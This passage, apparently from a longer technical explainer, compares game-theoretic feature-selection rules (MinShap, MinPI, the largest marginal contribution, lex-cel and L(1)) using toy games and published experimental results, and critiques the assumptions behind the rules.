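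MinShap also works on the noisy summary, Z, where rank-and-keep and forward selection failed. Z scores 0 because it adds nothing to a model that already has the three causes. A cause adds least when Z is the only other feature in the model. It then raises R² from 9/16 to 7/12, so each cause scores 1/48. Keeping every feature with a positive score gives the best subset.

If payoffs are exact and extra features never lower them, a feature with a positive MinShap score is always one that the best model needs. MinShap takes the minimum of a feature's contributions, one of which is its leave-one-out score. If the minimum is positive, the leave-one-out score is too, so the feature belongs to every best subset. MinShap can still drop a feature that the best model needs.

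Zheng and Raskutti rule this out with a condition called null monotonicity: if a feature adds nothing to a coalition S, it also adds nothing to any larger coalition that contains S. Their first theorem states that, under this condition, a feature's smallest contribution is zero exactly when its leave-one-out score is zero. The proof is short:

- If the smallest contribution is zero, the feature adds nothing to some coalition S. The set of all the other features contains S, so by null monotonicity the feature adds nothing to that set either.
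- If the leave-one-out score is zero, one of the contributions is zero. No contribution is negative, so the smallest is zero.

So MinShap selects the same features as a positive leave-one-out score when the condition holds, but may select fewer when it fails. In the secret-holder game, feature 1 (the error log) breaks the condition because it adds nothing alone but adds 3 when feature 2 is present. Its MinShap score is therefore 0. The two thermometers also score 0, because each adds nothing to the other. MinShap selects no features in this game, while the leave-one-out score still identifies the log.

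### When the condition holds

Zheng and Raskutti derive null monotonicity by assuming that variables in the causal diagram are independent only where the arrows imply it (faithfulness) and that the outcome does not affect any feature. Their Lemma 2 states that, under these assumptions, a feature that is independent of the outcome given some set of features stays independent given any larger set.

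The lemma is too strong as printed. Suppose we want to predict a river's level. Rain raises the river and wets the street, and a burst pipe also wets the street. Knowing only about the burst pipe doesn't help us predict the river's level. But once we know the street is wet, learning of the burst pipe makes rain less likely, so we should expect a lower river. Both assumptions hold here, yet adding the wet street has made an uninformative feature informative. The proof covers only the case where the outcome itself affects the added feature, and omits cases like this one, where rain affects both.

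The theorem still holds, because it depends only on the largest set, which contains all the other features. Once we also know whether it rained, the pipe is uninformative again. In general, a feature that is independent of the outcome given some set can't be a direct cause, since no other feature can block a direct arrow. Conversely, suppose a feature isn't a direct cause. The outcome affects no feature, so every path from this feature to the outcome ends with an arrow from another feature that is a direct cause. The largest set includes all of these direct causes, so it blocks every path.

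The secret-holder game violates the second assumption, since the temperature affects the thermometer readings. Zheng and Raskutti call the assumption standard in machine learning, reasoning that the outcome is a function of the features. But many models predict a cause from its effects, such as a disease from its symptoms.

The choice of payoff can also break the condition. In the bank example, the change in the balance affects neither d, whether the transaction is a deposit or a withdrawal, nor k, the exact amount. But k adds nothing alone and 4 when d is already included. MinShap scores d at 6 and k at 0, so it drops a feature that the best subset needs. Lemma 2 is about independence, and the change in the balance does depend on the amount, since a large amount means a large change in one direction or the other. The share of variance explained doesn't reflect this, because it measures only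 how well a model predicts the average change, which is zero for every amount. Zheng and Raskutti give squared error as an example of a suitable loss, but a contribution of zero under squared error doesn't imply independence. A payoff that scores the whole predicted distribution would give k some credit on its own.

### Estimating a minimum from data

Checking every coalition is infeasible, so the algorithm samples K random orders and takes a feature's smallest contribution among them. It can identify an unneeded feature only if at least one order places that feature after a set of features that makes it uninformative. If that set has s members, a random order does this with probability 1/(s + 1), since each of the s + 1 features is equally likely to come last. With s = 8 and 50 orders, the chance of at least one such order is 1 − (8/9)⁵⁰, or 99.7%. The number of orders needed therefore depends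 on the size of that set, not on the total number of features.

Using more orders also raises the chance of losing a needed feature, because its estimated contribution has to pass a significance threshold in every order. If it passes each time with probability 98%, independently, it passes in all of 50 orders only 36% of the time. Zheng and Raskutti recognise this problem and offer a less strict test that requires a significant contribution in only some of the orders.

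A minimum can also be so small that it is hard to detect. In the noisy-summary example, each cause has a leave-one-out score of 1/8, six times its MinShap score, so the leave-one-out effect should be easier to detect.

The main simulations used 20 features, 3,000 samples and 50 orders, with four formulas for the outcome. MinShap was more accurate than three standard methods: a leave-one-out test, the lasso (a linear regression that sets some coefficients to zero), and the generalised covariance measure (GCM), which tests whether a feature and the outcome are still correlated after using the other features to predict both. The features selected with MinShap also varied less between simulations than those selected with the leave-one-out test. The table gives the average overlap between two selected sets, which is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either.

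| Outcome | MinShap | Leave-one-out | Leave-one-out, repeated on subsamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly linear | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Non-linear | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Conditional interactions | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The last column shows results from running the leave-one-out test on many random halves of the data and keeping each feature the test selected in at least 80% of them. This repetition removed most of MinShap's advantage in both accuracy and stability, but took much longer to run. Plain leave-one-out and GCM did better than MinShap when samples were small or many features mattered.

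On real data, MinShap kept fewer features, usually at the price of a slightly higher error. These are the results with XGBoost:

| Data | MinShap: kept, error | Leave-one-out: kept, error | GCM: kept, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality (11 features) | 4, 0.405 | 4, 0.403 | 6, 0.404 |
| California housing (8) | 4, 0.328 | 7, 0.326 | 7, 0.326 |
| Diabetes (10) | 2, 3455 | 4, 3311 | 4, 3228 |

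Halving the number of housing features with almost no loss of accuracy is a good result for anyone who wants a small model. With random forests, however, MinShap kept three housing features to GCM's seven and had a 9% higher error, so some of the features it dropped were evidently useful.

None of these comparisons included a ranking by Shapley value. They show that MinShap is a competitive selection method, but not how much of its performance is due to replacing the average with the minimum.

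### Deleting only harmful features

The Min-Marginal Power Index, or MinPI, applies the minimum to a game with only two payoffs. Shi and Zhao give a coalition a payoff of 1 if its performance reaches a quota, by default 95% of the full model's performance, and 0 otherwise. A feature's smallest contribution is then −1, 0 or 1:

| Smallest contribution | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | harmful | some coalition meets the quota until the feature joins |
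| 0 | neutral | neither harmful nor decisive |
| 1 | decisive | every coalition misses the quota without the feature and meets it with the feature |

Only harmful features are candidates for deletion. In the taxicab game, feature 3 is decisive and features 1 and 2 are neutral, so MinPI keeps all three. It can't delete any feature when adding features never lowers the payoff. Subtracting 2 from the payoff for each feature used makes feature 1 harmful. The full set is then worth 4, the quota is 3.8, and adding feature 1 to feature 2 lowers the payoff from 5 to 3. Feature 2 remains neutral, so MinPI keeps it even though the best subset is still {3}.

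A feature is decisive only if it meets the quota alone and no coalition without it can, so a game can have at most one decisive feature, as in the taxicab game. In the secret-holder game, all three features are neutral.

Shi and Zhao tested the method on the six data sets mentioned earlier, with five random splits of each. They deleted the harmful features only if performance on validation data stayed within a small margin of the full model's. On average this removed 12.5% of the features and changed performance on new data by −0.0003. Nearly all the deletions came from Madelon and Abalone.

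The earlier comparison of deletions by SHAP and Banzhaf value used the same counts. The table shows the results for MinPI and for deletion by the smallest estimated contribution, as in MinShap.

| Data | All features | MinPI | Lowest SHAP | Smallest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madelon (AUC) | 0.788 | 0.792 | 0.799 | 0.786 |
| Abalone (R²) | 0.540 | 0.534 | 0.533 | 0.525 |

The methods did not differ significantly across all six data sets (p = 0.89), but this is weak evidence that they are equally good, because on four of the data sets even random deletion left performance within 0.001 of the full model's.

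These results suggest that deleting a moderate number of features with low SHAP values often does little harm in practice. If a needed feature had been at the bottom of the SHAP ranking, as the causes are in the noisy-summary example, deleting it should have lowered performance more than MinPI's deletions did. There is no sign of that on Madelon or Abalone. But the experiment could not detect the problem in the taxicab game, where keeping unneeded features wastes effort without reducing accuracy. It also did not reduce the features to the smallest adequate set, where an unneeded feature is most likely to displace a needed one.

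MinPI's labels also depend heavily on the settings. In a single run on credit card fraud data, raising the quota from 95% to 99% increased the share of deleted features from 3% to 59%. On Abalone, the same change reduced it from 50% to zero.

### The largest contribution

Catav and colleagues take the opposite approach and score a feature by the most it adds to any coalition. Each taxicab feature adds most when it joins the empty coalition, so the scores are 3, 7 and 10. The unneeded features get half the total, compared with 40% under the Shapley value.

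This would be a poor way to choose a model, but Catav and colleagues have a different purpose. They distinguish an engineer who wants to understand a particular model from a scientist who uses models to study something in the world, such as a disease. If two genes carry the same information about the disease, a model may need only one of them, but the scientist may want to investigate either in the laboratory.

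The three axioms follow from this aim. The first is that a feature's importance must be at least its leave-one-out score. The second is that removing other features from the data must never increase that importance. The third is that the scoring rule must give the lowest scores of all the rules that meet the first two axioms.

The taxicab game shows why the result is the maximum. If we remove features 2 and 3, feature 1 is the only one left and has a leave-one-out score of 3, so its importance in the reduced data is at least 3. Restoring features 2 and 3 can't lower that importance. The same argument works for any coalition if we keep only that coalition and the feature being scored. A feature's importance must therefore be at least as high as each of its marginal contributions, and the lowest score that satisfies this is the largest contribution.

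Adding an exact copy of a feature leaves the existing scores unchanged, but the scores no longer add up to the full payoff. The taxicab scores sum to 20, and the scores of any set of features sum to at least that set's payoff.

Catav and colleagues tested the rule on 50 genes from 571 breast cancer patients. They measured how well each method ranked the genes known to be related to the disease, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

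| Method | Top 3 genes | Top 20 genes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Payoff alone | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Shapley value | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.30 | 0.44 |

When they added three copies of each method's top gene, the top three genes stayed the same when ranked by largest contribution but changed considerably when ranked by Shapley value. Ranking genes by their payoff on their own did almost as well in the first test and didn't change at all in the second, probably because these genes have few strong synergies. When a gene adds less to larger coalitions, its largest contribution equals its payoff on its own.

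In the secret-holder game, which does have synergy, scoring each feature by its largest contribution gives the log 3 and each thermometer 10. A thermometer scores 10 because adding it to the log raises the payoff from 0 to 10. Someone who kept the top two features would choose both thermometers, as they would with Shapley values.

### Ranking by the best coalitions

Lexicographic excellence, or lex-cel, uses only the order of the coalitions' payoffs. *Lexicographic solutions for coalitional rankings* (Algaba, Moretti and colleagues, 2021) uses it to rank football players by the performance of the combinations they played in. Gourvès and colleagues use it to rank features.

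We first group the coalitions by payoff, from best to worst, and count how often each feature appears in each group. The feature with the most appearances in the best group ranks first. The next group matters only if there is a tie, and so on. For the taxicab game, the counts are:

| Payoff | Coalitions | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | {3}, {1, 3}, {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} | 2 | 2 | 4 |
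| 7 | {2}, {1, 2} | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | {1} | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Feature 3 ranks first, and the second row puts feature 2 ahead of feature 1. In the secret-holder game, the log ranks first because it belongs to all three coalitions with a payoff of 10, while each thermometer belongs to only two. The top two features are the log and a thermometer, which form a best subset. Lex-cel also chooses correctly in the other games used earlier to compare rank-and-keep with forward selection: the noisy summary, the duplicates, the alarms and the matching switches.

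Gourvès and colleagues show that lex-cel is the only ranking rule that satisfies four axioms, building on a theorem by Aleandri and colleagues. The Shapley ranking also satisfies two of them: symmetry, and the requirement that a strictly more desirable feature rank higher. The other two are:

- Coalitional anonymity: the order of two features depends only on how the coalitions that contain exactly one of them rank. The size of those coalitions and their other members don't matter.
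- Independence from the worst set: if one feature ranks strictly above another, splitting the lowest group of coalitions into finer grades does not change that.

The last axiom keeps the error log ranked above the thermometers in the secret-holder game. The log alone is the worst coalition, which is enough to lose it that position under the Shapley value. Under lex-cel, a feature's poor performance in the worst coalitions can't outweigh its advantage in the best ones.

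Coalitional anonymity is harder to justify. Gourvès and colleagues argue that a coalition's size should not matter if nobody has decided in advance how many features to select. But feature selection usually favours small subsets, and ignoring size can lead to the wrong selection. In the loan-approval example with the logical payoff, the best subset is the guarantor and the collateral, which each belong to 3,061 sufficient coalitions. The job, which needs any two of the ten documents, belongs to 4,063. Lex-cel therefore ranks the job first, and its top two features are not enough for approval.

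Algaba and colleagues introduced a variant called L⁽¹⁾ that corrects the ranking in this example. Within each group of equal payoff, it compares appearances in the smallest coalitions first. The smallest sufficient coalition is the guarantor with the collateral, so these two rank at the top. The same happens whenever there is only one best subset. If that subset has k features, no other coalition of k or fewer features reaches the highest payoff, so its members take the top k places.

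L⁽¹⁾ can still fail when several subsets are tied for best. If the best pairs are {A, B}, {A, C}, {D, E} and {D, F}, it ranks A and D first, although {A, D} is not one of the best pairs.

Neither ranking shows how many features are enough. In the taxicab game, for example, the order 3, 2, 1 doesn't show that feature 3 is enough on its own. We could add features in rank order until the payoff reaches its maximum, which gives {3} in that game and the log with a thermometer in the secret-holder game. But an exact ranking, like exact Shapley values, requires the payoff of every coalition, and we could find the best subset directly from those payoffs. *Lexicographic Social Ranking on Monotonic Coalitional Rankings* (Fritz and Moretti, 2026) gives formulas that need only the smallest coalitions that reach each payoff level, but the worst-case computation is still exponential.

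### Lexicographic excellence without ties

Many payoffs in the examples above are exactly tied, but payoffs estimated from real data rarely are. Without ties, lex-cel becomes a much simpler rule. Gourvès and colleagues prove that lex-cel ranks features by their leave-one-out scores if extra features never lower the payoff and the coalitions that leave out exactly one feature all have different payoffs.

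This follows from comparing two features, i and j. The best coalition that contains i but not j is the full set without j, and the best that contains j but not i is the full set without i. If leaving out j lowers the payoff less than leaving out i does, the full set without j has a higher payoff than any coalition that contains j but not i. So i, which has the higher leave-one-out score, also has the higher count in the first group where the two features' counts differ.

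Lex-cel therefore shares the weakness of leave-one-out scores in small models and ranks even an almost noise-free summary below its three causes. Fritz and Moretti note that L⁽¹⁾ gives the same ranking as lex-cel when no payoffs tie, so it has the same problem. Treating nearly equal payoffs as ties might help, but the modeller would have to choose a tolerance.

Gourvès and colleagues also propose a shortcut that needs only the full set and the coalitions that leave out one feature. It gives each feature its leave-one-out score plus an equal share of the rest of the full payoff. In the taxicab game, the leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 3, so each feature gets a third of the remaining 7 points, and the final scores are 2.33, 2.33 and 5.33. The ranking is still useful, but the unneeded features now have 47% of the credit.

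Gourvès and colleagues ranked the features separately for each case, kept the top k at their actual values, and perturbed the others 1,000 times. Lex-cel's top features gave smaller errors than SHAP's in most experiments, especially for regression and for larger k. The shortcut was less accurate than exact lex-cel but more accurate than SHAP. Exact lex-cel was faster than SHAP on data sets with up to 13 features but took almost twice as long on one with 15.

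The test somewhat favours lex-cel, whose payoff measures how far predictions move when features outside the coalition are perturbed. The experiment measures something similar. The model also stayed fixed, so the experiments do not show how accurate a new model trained on the selected features would be.

The final table applies each rule to the two games. For rules that only score or rank features, "kept" means the top feature in the taxicab game and the top two in the secret-holder game, matching the sizes of the best subsets.

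| Rule | Taxicab: 1, 2, 3 | Kept | Secret holder: 1, 2, 3 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1, 3, 6 | {3} | 2, 4, 4 | {2, 3} |
| MinShap | 0, 0, 3 | {3} | 0, 0, 0 | none |
| MinPI, 95% quota | neutral, neutral, decisive | all | all neutral | all |
| Largest contribution | 3, 7, 10 | {3} | 3, 10, 10 | {2, 3} |
| Lex-cel | 3rd, 2nd, 1st | {3} | 1st, joint 2nd, joint 2nd | {1, 2} or {1, 3} |
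| L⁽¹⁾ | 3rd, 2nd, 1st | {3} | 1st, joint 2nd, joint 2nd | {1, 2} or {1, 3} |
| Lex-cel shortcut | 2.33, 2.33, 5.33 | {3} | 5.33, 2.33, 2.33 | {1, 2} or {1, 3} |
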